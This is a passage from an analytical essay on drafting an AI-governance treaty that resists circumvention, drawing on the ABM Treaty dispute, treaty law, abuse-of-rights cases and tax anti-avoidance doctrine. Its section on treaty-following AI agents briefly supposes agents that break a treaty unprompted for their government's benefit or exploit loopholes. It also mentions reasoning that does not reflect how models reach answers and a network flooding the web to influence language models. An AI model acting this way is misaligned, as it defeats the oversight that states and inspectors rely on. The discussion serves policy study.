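### A new kind of AI system

Suppose a government that is party to the AI treaty uses 4 × 10^25 operations to build a system that has no weights. Its computers write billions of short programs, test them, and combine the best ones until the result can do most of a software engineer's work. The government says it needs no licence because everyone at the negotiations understood an "AI model" to be a set of weights and "training" to mean adjusting them, and because Annex A mentions only methods used for such models. The other parties reply that Annex E covers work that produces the same result, and the government answers that nobody agreed to regulate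 ordinary software.

The ABM dispute suggests several ways to prevent this.

**A clause for future technology.** In a March 1987 memorandum, Nitze wrote that Statement D was so vague because the American negotiators wanted to cover future technologies but could not define components whose nature they did not know. A definition by function avoids this problem if it marks any listed items as examples. For AI, a drafter could define a model as a program that works by methods a computer found and no person wrote. This definition might include some harmless software, but very little of that software takes 10^25 operations to make.

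The clause also has to cover mixtures of old and new technology. Some officials argued that a single component based on new principles would exempt a whole missile defence system from the treaty's main articles. Nitze asked whether the United States would accept this argument if the Soviets put a new guidance device on their existing interceptors, and concluded that, as a matter of common sense, it would not. A developer could similarly add a small program without weights to an ordinary model and call the combination a new technology.

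Even a good definition leaves terms to argue about. In the February 1987 memorandum, Sofaer noted that the ABM Treaty did not define a "component" based on new principles. The Federation of American Scientists observed that many SDI tests would be inconsistent with the treaty if its terms were read more strictly. A numerical limit leaves less room for such arguments, and limb (a) already sets one on operations.

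**An agreed record.** The ABM negotiators had a good method for recording how each side read the treaty, but they did not use it enough. They sorted the statements accompanying the treaty into those both delegations had initialled, "common understandings" reached in the talks, and those made by one side alone. In January 1972, for example, the Americans asked whether the Soviets shared their view that the ban on mobile land-based systems ruled out any launcher or radar that wasn't of a permanent, fixed type. In April the Soviets confirmed "a general common understanding", and the published record includes both statements. If the delegations had published Karpov's answer about future components in the same way, Sofaer would have had very little basis for reinterpreting the treaty.

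Before signing, negotiators of an AI agreement should ask each other how the text applies to hard cases, then publish the answers. Private notes are a poor substitute. A senator writing in The New York Review of Books complained that Sofaer and Nunn had both found support in the secret record and that consulting it "resolved nothing". That is a little unfair to Nunn, who had the stronger argument, but other governments could not check either account.

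**A joint commission.** The ABM Treaty's commission was the obvious place to raise a new reading, but McFarlane announced his on television first. The commission later negotiated much of the 1997 package, so it could be useful when both governments wanted an answer. But it could act only by agreement, and a government that benefits from a deadlock has no reason to agree. The drafter therefore has to decide whether a new system is allowed while its legality is in dispute. Prohibiting it until the commission decides otherwise gives its owner a reason to settle the dispute quickly, whereas allowing it until the commission objects rewards delay.

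**A ruling by outsiders.** Of these measures, only a binding ruling can end a deadlock. Military powers object, with some reason, that a panel that misunderstood a new technology could ban something harmless or permit something dangerous. They can also disable a court they dislike. In 2019 the United States left the World Trade Organization's appeals body unable to hear cases by blocking the appointment of new judges. A drafter can guard against this by having the parties approve a long list of panellists when they join, then drawing names from it by lot. If governments reject binding rulings, a published non-binding opinion is still useful, because a government that ignores it has to explain why.

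**Domestic checks.** Congress did more to preserve the narrow reading than any international body, because it controlled the money and could demand the records. But Nunn became a committee chairman only because the Democrats had won the Senate in 1986, and the Soviet legislature could not have stopped its own government. Domestic checks can also prevent useful clarifications, as they did with the 1997 agreements, and the Senate did not stop a later president from leaving the treaty. A legislature is a useful second barrier where it is independent.

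These measures fit into one new paragraph of Annex A and a new annex:

> **Annex A**
>
> 9. **"AI model" means a program that performs tasks by methods that a computer found and no person wrote, whatever the technology. "Training" means any automated process that finds or improves such methods. A program with weights is only one example. A new component does not take the rest of a system outside this Treaty.**
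>
> **Annex F**
>
> 1. **A Party that believes this Treaty does not cover a new technology must ask the Parties' joint commission before it carries out or permits the work. Until the question is settled, the Treaty applies.**
> 2. **The commission decides questions of interpretation by consensus. If it has not done so within 60 days, any Party may refer the question to five panellists, drawn by lot from a list that the Parties approved. They rule within 90 days. Their ruling binds every Party but may not change a numerical limit.**
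> 3. **The Parties publish every interpretation they agree on, including those from the negotiations. No Party may rely on notes of the negotiations that it did not share with the others before signing.**
> 4. **If a Party told its legislature what this Treaty means in order to obtain approval, it may not propose a more permissive interpretation without the legislature's consent.**

The system without weights now needs a licence, because a computer found its methods. If the government disagrees, it can get a ruling within about five months of asking, but it can't start work in the meantime. That delay is a drawback of the rule, and a rival could impose it on a harmless project by withholding consensus. The dispute over analogue chips can go to the same panel. A government that ignores the panel's ruling is in breach and can no longer describe the matter as a difference of opinion.

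The panel would find other cases harder. A developer might link ten thousand licensed models through connections that engineers designed by hand, so that together the models can do far more than any one alone. Because no computer found a new method, there is no training and no new model under the wording of paragraph 9, even if the result is as capable as a model that would need a licence. If the published record doesn't mention such arrangements either, the panel will need general principles for judging whether a party that complies with the wording is still performing the treaty honestly.

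## Applying good faith and abuse of rights to a treaty party

Annex E, the anti-circumvention clause, would probably settle the case of the ten thousand linked models, because together they do what a model that needs a licence would do. But many treaties have no such clause. An adjudicator then has to rely on the general law of treaties, which requires parties to act in good faith and sets rules for interpreting a treaty's text.

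### Four articles and the order of using them

Most of this law is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). More than 110 states have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts that much of the Convention reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign anything. Four of its articles bear on circumvention:

| Article | In plain words |
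|---|---|
| 18 | A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before it takes effect, unless the state has made clear that it will not join. |
| 26 | Parties must perform a treaty in good faith. |
| 31 | An interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of its object and purpose. |
| 32 | An interpreter may use the negotiating record to confirm that reading, or to find the meaning if Article 31 leaves it unclear or leads to an absurd result. |

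"Object and purpose" means what the treaty as a whole is meant to achieve. An adjudicator usually works in this order:

1. Find out whether the treaty is in force for the state. If it is, Article 26 applies. If the state has only signed, Article 18 does.
2. Take the ordinary meaning of the disputed words, unless the parties intended a special one.
3. Read those words with the rest of the text, including the preamble and annexes. Take account of later agreements between the parties, and of later practice that shows they agree on a meaning.
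4. If more than one meaning remains, prefer the one that serves the purpose.
5. Consult the negotiating record.
6. Apply the result to what the state did, and ask whether it performed the treaty in good faith.

Steps 2 to 4 are formally a single operation, and judges move back and forth between them. The negotiating record comes later, although both sides in the ABM dispute relied on it heavily.

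Article 18 matters for AI because a model can still be used after its training run ends. Suppose a government signs the AI treaty and then helps a company finish a training run of 10^27 operations a week before the treaty takes effect. Article 18 doesn't forbid everything the treaty will later ban, so ordinary training can continue. The other signatories would have to show that this model defeats the treaty's purpose, for instance because it can already design its own successors. The government could also end its duty under Article 18 by announcing that it won't join the treaty, as the United States did in 2002 with the statute of the International Criminal Court.

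### What purpose can and cannot change

Under paragraph 2 of Annex A, "merging models counts as training", but it is unclear whether the ten thousand linked models have merged. AI researchers usually use "merging" for combining weights, and the linked models keep their weights separate. In ordinary English, though, companies merge when they begin to operate as one, and models could do the same. The other activities in paragraph 2 all change a model, which favours the narrow, technical meaning. But under paragraph 9 a program with weights is only one example of a model, which favours the broad one. If the treaty's purpose is to have someone examine very capable AI before it exists, that also favours the broad meaning, and a panel could reasonably choose it. A government that wanted the technical meaning would have to establish that the parties intended it.

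**A clear text.** A developer uses a better method to train a model with 9.9 × 10^24 operations, and the model is more capable than any that has a licence. The treaty's purpose again favours examining the model. But "more than 10^25 operations" has only one meaning, and a panel that required a licence would be lowering a limit that only the parties can change. The exception for absurd results doesn't alter this, because it only lets the panel consult the negotiating record, which would show that the negotiators chose 10^25.

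A treaty's purpose therefore helps against circumvention only where the wording allows an interpretation based on it, and only if the parties have agreed on what the purpose is. The sample clause still doesn't state one.

### Abuse of rights

A state abuses a right when it uses a power it holds under a treaty in an unreasonable way that defeats its obligations to others. A loose domestic analogy is the British bus lane, which a firm with a bus permit could fill with empty buses to keep its competitors out.

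Article 300 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires parties to fulfil their obligations in good faith and to exercise their rights without abusing them. In 2013 the convention's tribunal held, in a case between Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Spain, that a state can't rely on Article 300 alone and has to name the specific right or duty at issue.

Lawyers disagree about whether abuse of rights is a separate rule or just good faith applied to rights. *Philip Morris Asia Ltd. v. Australia*, a case note from 2017, treats the doctrine's definition and legal status as open questions. The disagreement matters less than the amount of argument suggests, because both views require identifying a right first. The doctrine therefore works better against a party that misuses an exemption than against one that exploits a gap. A ministry that uses Annex C to disguise a commercial project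 is exercising a right that the treaty gives it. The developer of the linked models exercises no such right, unless the general freedom to do whatever a treaty doesn't forbid counts as one.

### Turtles and the American shrimp ban

Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets unless the nets have an escape hatch called a turtle excluder device. A 1989 US law banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm turtles, except from countries that the United States had certified. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States relied on an exception for measures that conserve exhaustible natural resources.

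The WTO's Appellate Body accepted in 1998 that the law itself fell within the exception. But governments may not apply any of these exceptions as a means of "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" or as a disguised restriction on trade. The judges called this condition an expression of good faith. They saw their task as balancing one member's right to use an exception against the other members' right to trade.

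The judges then looked at what American officials had done. In practice, the officials certified only countries with essentially the same programme as the American one, whatever the local conditions. They turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when it had been caught with the approved device, which the judges found hard to reconcile with protecting turtles. The United States had also negotiated a turtle agreement with countries in the Americas, but had not seriously tried to negotiate one with the four complainants before imposing the ban.

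When WTO members adopted the ruling against the United States on 6 November 1998, they recommended that it bring the ban into line with its obligations. The United States kept the ban but began to accept programmes that were comparable in effect, and in 2001 the Appellate Body found the revised version lawful.

The judges used the Vienna Convention's method of treaty interpretation. They read the old exception in light of the WTO's newer preamble, which mentions sustainable development, because a preamble should add "colour, texture and shading" to the text. They consulted the negotiating record only to confirm their reading, and found that Britain had proposed the condition in 1946 to prevent abuse of the exceptions.

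This is good evidence that a tribunal can detect abuse without determining anyone's intent, as the International Court of Justice did in the whaling judgment. It is weaker evidence for a general doctrine of abuse of rights, because the text already prohibited abusing the exceptions.

### Complaints without a breach

Trade law also allows non-violation complaints, in which a government objects to a measure that breaks no rule but takes away a benefit the government could reasonably expect from the agreement.

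Chile brought an early complaint of this kind. In 1947 Australia promised to let in Chilean sodium nitrate, a fertiliser, free of duty. At the time it subsidised both sodium nitrate and a competing fertiliser, ammonium sulphate. In 1949 it ended the subsidy for sodium nitrate but kept the other. A working party found no breach, since Australia had never promised to keep the subsidy. But it also found that Chile had reasonably assumed Australia would treat the two products alike, and that the change had upset the competition between them. The two governments then settled.

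The complainant has to identify a government measure and a benefit that the complainant could legitimately expect, and show that the measure harmed that benefit. The United States failed this test in 1998, when it argued that Japanese rules on distribution and shops had kept Kodak film out of Japan. Few such complaints have succeeded. Even when one does, the losing government doesn't have to withdraw the measure, only to work out an adjustment that satisfies the other side.

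That mildness is an advantage for an AI treaty, because a government can more easily accept that it has upset a bargain than that it has acted in bad faith. Annex E likewise requires correction without proof of intent. The word "expect" is the weak point, because the parties to an AI treaty expect safety, which is much harder to measure than a particular tariff on a particular product. A complaint would therefore need a firmer standard, such as the capabilities of a model that needs a licence.

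### Companies that moved to gain a treaty

Investment treaties let an investor from one state take the government of another to arbitration. A company not covered by a suitable treaty can sometimes gain the protection of one by transferring its business to a subsidiary in a different country. Tribunals have had to decide when this is sensible planning and when it is an abuse.

On 29 April 2010 Australia announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. Philip Morris held its Australian business through Switzerland, which had no investment treaty with Australia (Tobacco Control Laws, *Philip Morris Asia v Australia*). In February 2011 the group moved the business to its company in Hong Kong, which did have one. Australia enacted the law on 21 November 2011, and the Hong Kong company began arbitration the same day (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2016).

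The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* records that Philip Morris had met the treaty's conditions on timing. It owned the business before the law existed, and the Australian Treasury had written that it had no objection to the transfer. The tribunal still dismissed the claim. It held that abuse of rights does not require proof of bad faith, and that an investor commits it by restructuring to gain a treaty's protection when a specific dispute is foreseeable, meaning there is a "reasonable prospect" of the measure that would cause it.

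Philip Morris argued that the law's passage had been uncertain, because Australia changed its prime minister and then had a minority government. The tribunal answered that the government had never withdrawn the plan. The company also gave tax and business reasons for the move, but it didn't call the people who had made the decision or produce internal papers that explained it. The tribunal concluded that treaty protection was the main reason for the move, if not the only one.

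Other tribunals had asked similar questions with different results:

| Case | What the investor did | Test | Result on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobil v. Venezuela (2010) | Put its oil projects under a Dutch company | Did the dispute already exist? | Abuse for existing disputes, not for later ones |
| Pac Rim v. El Salvador (2012) | Moved a mining company from the Cayman Islands to the United States | Was a specific dispute very highly probable? | No abuse |
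| Tidewater v. Venezuela (2013) | Put a shipping business under a Barbados company shortly before Venezuela seized it | Was the dispute reasonably foreseeable? | No abuse |
| Gremcitel v. Peru (2015) | Transferred shares to a French relative just before Peru restricted the use of the land | Was the dispute foreseeable, and did the investor mean to use the treaty? | Abuse |

Williams (2016), in *Philip Morris v Australia award released*, contrasts the Philip Morris test with the stricter one in Pac Rim. A company that moves when it thinks a new law is 40% likely has probably acted too late under the Philip Morris test but in time under the Pac Rim test. A drafter who borrows the idea should state which test applies.

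The Philip Morris test is also less objective than it looks. The tribunal didn't require proof of bad faith, but it examined the company's reasons and accepted that a restructuring with an independent justification would not normally be an abuse. In practice, once Australia had shown that the dispute was foreseeable, Philip Morris had to explain the restructuring convincingly. This is fair, because the company had the documents.

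The same reasoning could apply to Annex C. Suppose a company learns in March that foreign inspectors will visit its data centre in May. In April the defence ministry takes over the company's largest training run and declares it work for the armed forces, which keeps the inspectors out. The other parties can prove the dates. If the ministry had planned the project before anyone mentioned an inspection, it can then show that.

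### Judging a government

In these cases, the investor needs the tribunal to hear its claim, so the tribunal can defeat an abuse simply by refusing. Under an AI treaty, however, a government that has hidden a training run only wants to be left alone, so a ruling against it achieves little unless it leads to inspectors gaining access.

Governments also have principled objections to these doctrines. One is that a treaty rarely has a single purpose. The whaling convention was meant to both conserve whales and develop the whaling industry, and an AI treaty might aim to prevent disasters while spreading the benefits of AI. A judge can then favour almost any result by choosing which purpose to stress. The drafter can reduce this problem by stating one purpose narrowly, but can't remove it, because governments often manage to agree on a text only by leaving its aims unsettled.

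Another objection is that states accept only the duties they sign. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* describes American complaints that the Appellate Body's "judicial activism" restricted the government's ability to regulate in the public interest. Defenders reply that the agreements are vague and that interpretation always leaves some choice. A better reply for abuse of rights is that the other parties gave their consent too. The WTO's judges have said that a member that abuses an exception badly enough turns its own obligation into an optional one, and no party agreed to that. But the objection has force against a judge who fills a real gap in a treaty, and a powerful state can respond by disabling the tribunal, as the United States did with the Appellate Body.

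Bad faith is easier to prove than it first appears. The tribunals in the shrimp and Philip Morris cases relied on conduct, dates and missing explanations, and a panel could do the same with chip records and training logs. A government that plans carefully can still prepare a plausible file in advance, but this takes time and requires many people to keep a secret.

The most serious problem is that most arms treaties give no court compulsory jurisdiction, the power to hear a case even if the accused state objects. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START all left disputes to joint commissions. Good faith still binds the parties to such treaties, and a government can cite it when it demands an explanation or suspends its own performance. But without a court, each government judges the other's conduct, and an accusation of bad faith can become a pretext for leaving. The panel in Annex F is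 therefore more useful than any further refinement of the doctrine.

### AI agents built to follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a different kind of safeguard. States would build their AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to obey instructions unless an action would violate a chosen treaty. Before acting, an agent would:

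1. look for treaty problems in its goal or its plan;
2. find the relevant provision and work out its possible meanings;
3. consult other rules or an arbitral body's rulings if the text is unclear;
4. estimate how likely the action is to be a breach, and refuse if the risk is above an agreed level.

Inspectors would need to watch less closely if AI agents were designed to refuse to help break the treaty, because an official who wanted to break it would need their help. By contrast, an agent loyal only to its government might break the treaty without being asked because doing so served the government's interests, and other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered it.

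By default the agents would interpret the treaty under Articles 31 and 32, so they would face the same problems those articles already raise. The paper recommends a clear statement of purpose, because an agent that receives only a list of limits may find ways around them. A harder problem, which the paper also acknowledges, is that states will probably want agents that behave somewhat like a government's lawyer, who looks for a defensible reading that suits the client, rather than a neutral judge, who looks for the best reading. Most circumvention rests on a defensible reading, so such an agent might be very good at finding loopholes even though it would refuse to commit a breach.

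Some of the technical problems also concern interpretation:

- **Reasons.** The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that language models could describe the correct method for identifying customary law but had not used it to reach their answers. A panel that reads an agent's written reasons may therefore learn little about why it acted.
- **Sources.** Article 31 makes the parties' later practice relevant. A government could flood the internet with false accounts of that practice. Researchers found in 2025 that a pro-Russian network was publishing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. Agents could avoid this by relying only on an agreed archive.
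- **Teams.** As with divided design work, each agent in a team may conclude that its own part is lawful even though the whole is not.

Legal skill is probably a smaller obstacle than verification. In the 2025 Jessup competition, a contest for law students, anonymous AI-written submissions earned average to superior scores, though judges found their substantive analysis weaker than their organisation. For verification, other governments would have to confirm that a state runs the approved agents, that nobody has altered them, and that the state runs no others in a hidden data centre. Those checks are close to the ones the agents were supposed to replace.

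The proposal is most useful for limb (b) of the sample clause. An agent that won't help design a more capable model without a valid approval would stop many careless breaches and some deliberate ones. It can't decide disputed cases for the parties, and the article itself suggests an arbitral body to keep the agents' interpretations in line with human judgment. That body could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, which would help human officials as much as the agents.

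### A stated purpose and a test for abuse

The sample clause can now begin with its purpose, and Annex F needs two more paragraphs:

> **The purpose of this Treaty is to ensure that nobody makes highly capable AI, by any method, until people with the authority to refuse have examined the risks.**
>
> **Annex F**
>
> 5. **The panel applies Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It may use the purpose of this Treaty to choose between meanings that the words can bear, but not to replace the words.**
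>
> 6. **A Party may not rely on an exception in this Treaty if it arranged to do so when there was a reasonable prospect of an inspection or licensing decision that the exception would avoid. This does not apply if the Party proves that it would have made the same arrangement anyway, for a reason that the exception is meant to serve. Nobody needs to prove bad faith.**

Paragraph 6 applies only to exceptions, so it doesn't affect a developer who stays below the limit of 10^25 operations. It does affect the ministry that took over a training run in April. If the ministry can't produce earlier plans, it loses the protection of Annex C for that run, and the foreign inspectors can visit. An honest ministry with an urgent need could also lose that protection if it kept poor records, which is a drawback of putting the burden of proof on the party that claims the exception.

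The panel will still have to decide whether the ministry "would have made the same arrangement anyway". Tax courts routinely answer that kind of question, but international tribunals have done so only occasionally.

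## Testing substance over form with rules from tax law

Tax courts face such questions because taxpayers can often choose the legal form of what they do. The owner of a company can take money out of it as a salary, a dividend or a loan, and each is taxed differently. If the form doesn't match what happened, a judge may ignore it and decide the tax based on what happened. Lawyers call this putting substance over form.

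### A company that existed for six days

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company called United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had simply handed them over, she would have owed income tax on a dividend. The US Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) describes what she did instead:

1. On 18 September she set up a new company, Averill.
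2. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to her.
3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares as its owner.
4. She sold them at once for $133,333.33.

Congress did not tax shares that an owner received as part of a "reorganization", and it defined that term to include a transfer of assets to a company with the same owner. Gregory's steps fitted that definition, so she reported only a capital gain of $76,007.88, the sale price minus part of her original costs. Capital gains had a lower tax rate.

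The Court accepted that Averill was a valid company and that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. It put Gregory's motive aside and asked whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". It decided that a reorganisation must reorganise a business. Averill never did any business, so Gregory had only moved shares from her company to herself, and she owed tax on a dividend.

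British judges took longer to reach a similar position. In 1981 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on a scheme that the farming company W. T. Ramsay had bought to avoid tax on a gain. The scheme produced a loss on one asset and a matching gain on another. Ramsay claimed the loss and argued that this gain was tax-free. The steps were all genuine, but the promoters had planned them in advance, so the judges looked at them together and found no real loss.

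Under the Ramsay principle, as later judges have explained it, a court interprets a tax provision in light of its purpose and then applies it to the facts, viewed realistically. But if Parliament has made a tax depend on a legal form or an exact date, judges apply that rule as written.

### The American two-part test

In 2010 Congress wrote the American courts' version of this approach, the economic substance doctrine, into section 7701(o) of the tax code. Preng, Webber and Vasquez's *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* traces the doctrine back to Gregory's case. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. Crowe's *Codified Economic Substance* explains that federal income tax effects don't count toward either requirement.

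Suppose a company pays a bank $1 million to arrange a circle of loans that earns $1.01 million before tax and saves $8 million in tax. The company can produce a memo about diversifying its lenders, which might satisfy the second part of the test. But a profit of $10,000 hardly changes its financial position, so the deal fails the first part and the company loses the tax saving. It also owes a penalty, even if it acted in good faith. The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the company did not disclose the transaction, according to Tax Controversy 360's *IRS Changes Position on Approval for Assertion of Codified Economic Substance Doctrine* (2022).

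### General rules in Britain, the EU and tax treaties

A general anti-avoidance rule lets a tax authority cancel the benefit of arrangements that are lawful in form but defeat the law's purpose. Britain has had one since 2013. *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020), from the British tax authority HMRC, sets out two stages. Officials first decide from the facts, not from anyone's private intentions, whether a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement. Many ordinary transactions meet that condition, but officials must also prove that the arrangement is abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

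Lawyers call this the "double reasonableness" test. A judge who thinks an arrangement is unreasonable must still accept it if someone else could reasonably disagree. But HMRC rules out the view that Parliament is responsible for getting the law right and that people may exploit its mistakes, even if an eminent lawyer holds that view.

The judge considers whether the result fits the policy behind the law, whether the steps are contrived and whether the arrangement exploits a defect in the law. A hairdresser who trades through a company for tax reasons is safe, since the law offers that choice. A corporate group that briefly transfers 26% of a subsidiary to an unrelated party, just to avoid a tax rule, has taken a contrived step.

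In a disputed case, HMRC must also get an opinion from three members of an independent advisory panel before it can finally cancel the tax advantage. Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) predicted that tax professionals would tolerate more avoidance than the public does. Most of the panel's published opinions have gone against the taxpayer, but HMRC chooses which cases to send. An AI panel would face the same criticism, because many people who understand large training runs have worked for the companies that carry them out.

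The general rule in Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive requires member states to ignore arrangements that are "not genuine" if a main purpose was to gain a tax advantage that defeats the object or purpose of the law. Arrangements are non-genuine "to the extent that" they lack "valid commercial reasons which reflect economic reality". The words "to the extent that" let an authority ignore one artificial step and leave the real business around it alone.

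Tax treaties have a similar rule, because companies used to route income through whichever country had the most favourable treaty. The OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures to Prevent BEPS* (base erosion and profit shifting, or moving profits to places that tax them lightly) adds a principal purpose test to existing treaties. A company loses a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining it was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement, unless granting the benefit would fit the object and purpose of the relevant provisions. According to Kluwer International Tax Blog's *What Does the PPT Say About Global Tax Governance* (2019), the tax authority must justify its conclusion about purpose, and the taxpayer must then show that the benefit fits the treaty.

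| Rule | Purpose that counts against the taxpayer | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| US economic substance test | No substantial purpose apart from federal income tax | A transaction also fails if it doesn't meaningfully change the taxpayer's position |
| British general rule | A tax advantage was a main purpose | Nobody could reasonably think the arrangement reasonable |
| EU directive | A tax advantage was a main purpose | The advantage defeats the law's purpose, and the arrangement lacks valid commercial reasons |
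| Principal purpose test | A treaty benefit was a principal purpose | The taxpayer can still show that the benefit fits the treaty's purpose |

*The Signalling Function of Article 29(9) of the OECD Model* argues that a separate reference to object and purpose seems unnecessary, because anyone interpreting a treaty must consider them anyway. That is largely right, though the principal purpose test also adds a question about the taxpayer's purpose and divides the burden of proof. *The PPT in Post-BEPS Tax Treaty Law* warns against using the test to impose requirements that the states never intended. Annex F already places the same limit on its panel.

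### Two companies and one product

These rules suggest four questions for an AI case, in this order:

1. What advantage did the developer gain?
2. What steps produced it?
3. Did each step have a real technical or commercial reason?
4. Does the result defeat the purpose of the rule?

Suppose a developer owns two companies. One trains a model for writing software and the other trains a model for scientific reasoning, each with 6 × 10^24 operations. Both companies release their models. Nine days later, the developer starts selling a product that uses a program written by its engineers to pass each problem back and forth between the two models.

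Neither model exceeds the limit in the sample clause. Annex A treats the companies as one developer, but the limit applies to each model. The annex would add the two totals if the developer had merged the weights, but the developer didn't merge them.

To identify the advantage, an inspector needs to know what the developer would otherwise have done. HMRC compares an abusive arrangement with the one the taxpayer would most likely have chosen to reach the same commercial goal, which isn't always the one with the highest tax. In this case the developer first planned a single model of 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That model would have needed a licence, so the developer avoided an examination. If the developer had first planned a single model of 9 × 10^24 operations, there would have been no examination to avoid, because that model wouldn't have needed a licence.

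The developer set up the second company a week after its lawyers explained the limit. Its engineers designed the connecting program before either training run began. The inspector should therefore look at the two runs, the releases and the product together, as the court did with the steps in Ramsay's case.

The developer's stated reason is that specialised models work better. That can be true, and it would explain having two models, but not two companies with the same staff and investors. The developer's own engineers had estimated that two models would cost 20% more than one and perform slightly worse. No other benefit appears in the records.

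Linking two models may add very little, and the pair can't be assumed to equal one model trained with twice the computation, so testers have to measure how well it performs. In this case, they find that the product performs as well as a licensed model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Nobody with the authority to refuse the product has examined it, so the arrangement defeats the treaty's purpose.

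The developer's best remaining argument is that Annex E permits methods that need less computation. But dividing the computation between two runs did not reduce it. Together, the runs used 1.2 × 10^25 operations, 20% more than the limit.

Changing one fact at a time gives different answers:

| Facts | Does the product need a licence? | Does the developer deserve a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| As above | Yes | Yes |
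| Tests show that the product is no more capable than the better of the two models | No | No |
| The second company was independent, and the developer bought it a year after both releases | Yes | No, if it applies for a licence before linking the models |

In the last row, nobody divided a training run to avoid the limit, so the third question has an innocent answer and the developer faces no penalty. The product still needs a licence under Annex E because it is just as capable.

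The developer's structure can become abusive even if it began innocently. AKD's *C.J.E.U. Nordcurrent Ruling* describes a decision by the EU's Court of Justice on a similar tax rule. The Court held that abuse requires both a non-genuine arrangement and a tax purpose, but that both can arise later if the company keeps the structure only for the tax advantage. Likewise, if the developer kept the two companies apart on paper just to go on selling the product without a licence, it would deserve a penalty from then on.

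### Do such rules reduce avoidance?

The best evidence is that general anti-avoidance rules reduce tax avoidance somewhat. *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) compared companies in countries that introduced or strengthened such a rule with companies in countries that had not, before and after each change. Avoidance fell by a statistically and economically significant amount. The effect was strongest among companies that had previously avoided the most tax, and where the taxpayer has the burden of proof.

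An earlier version of that study, with data from 1998 to 2017, estimated the increase in companies' reported tax rates at two percentage points or more. For a company with $100 million in profit, that is at least $2 million in extra tax. Comparing countries makes a coincidence less likely, but governments often tighten several tax rules together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one.

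The problem is worse in China, where a general rule and a new corporate tax law took effect on the same day in January 2008. In *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, Leung, Richardson and Taylor studied 517 Chinese companies from 2006 to 2010 and found that avoidance fell after the legislation took effect. They attribute this to the new legislation as a whole, so their result is weak evidence about the general rule alone. *Anti-avoidance rules against international tax planning*, an OECD publication, also reports that strong rules can reduce profit shifting, but it classifies countries without considering how well each one enforces its rules.

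Companies can also learn to imitate substance. *Do Substance Rules Have Substance?* (Gschossmann and Pfrang, 2026) studied a narrower kind of rule that taxes a parent company on the income of its foreign subsidiaries in low-tax countries. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice required governments to exempt subsidiaries with real economic activity from these rules. Multinationals subject to the rules then increased the share of their new subsidiaries located in low-tax countries by 28%, compared with multinationals from EU countries without such rules.

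Gschossmann and Pfrang then looked at the years after 2016, when more EU countries had to adopt these rules. The affected subsidiaries in low-tax countries spent more on staff but did not invest more, while related companies in high-tax countries cut staff. The groups had apparently moved employees, or at least reported that they had, instead of expanding.

An AI developer could do the same by having two companies train one model each. If inspectors look for separate offices and directors, the second company will soon have both. Inspectors should instead ask what would have been different if one company had trained both models. If the only difference is that it would have needed a licence, the separate offices and directors don't matter.

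General rules may also deter foreign investment. Cowx and Kerr, in *Anti-tax avoidance rules and the real effects on foreign direct investment*, found that growth in foreign investment fell by 7.4 to 13.1 percentage points after countries adopted any of three kinds of anti-avoidance rule, including general rules. Some of that investment may have existed only because of the avoidance, but the decline also appeared when they excluded investment that merely passed through a country. A government that applies a strict substance test to AI should therefore expect some developers to look for another country to operate from, and it will need rules like those in Annex D to reach them.

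### What changes when the subject is AI

Tax authorities have four advantages that an AI regulator may lack.

Tax authorities can measure the benefit of tax avoidance in money. An AI regulator can count computing operations, but the benefit of circumventing an AI rule is escaping an examination, and nobody knows what the examiners would have found. Capability tests are the nearest substitute for measuring that benefit, but they are much less exact than a tax bill.

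Taxpayers file returns every year, and officials routinely audit some of them. Under the sample clause, inspectors visit large data centres every year, but they can count a company's chips more easily than they can find out what it plans to build with them.

Courts have also decided thousands of tax cases, whereas an AI panel would start with no precedents. Even in tax law, Bloomberg Tax's *Courts Worldwide Diverge in Applying the Principal Purpose Test* (2024) found few precedents for that test, although more than 100 countries had signed up to it and it covered about 1,950 treaties.

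The biggest difference between tax law and AI regulation is the remedy. If a tax authority wins, it recalculates the bill as if the taxpayer had used an ordinary transaction, and if it loses, it refunds the money. Under the OECD's convention, an authority can also grant a company the benefit it would have received without the abusive arrangement. An AI regulator can order the developer to stop selling the two-model product. But if the companies published their weights, the order can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who has both models can write a program to connect them.

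A regulator should therefore apply the four questions before release whenever possible. It can also accept weaker evidence for a temporary order than for a penalty, because a mistaken order delays the developer by a few weeks, while a mistaken release may be impossible to undo.

These rules also rely on a state's power to compel the party it is judging. They should transfer fairly well to a national regulator that supervises companies, but they transfer less well to disputes between governments, because no government can audit another without its consent. *The PPT in Post-BEPS Tax Treaty Law* ends with the question of whether a comparable test should apply to states' own performance of their treaties. Annex F already contains a limited test of this kind, for a Party that arranges to use an exception when an inspection is in prospect.

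### Legal certainty

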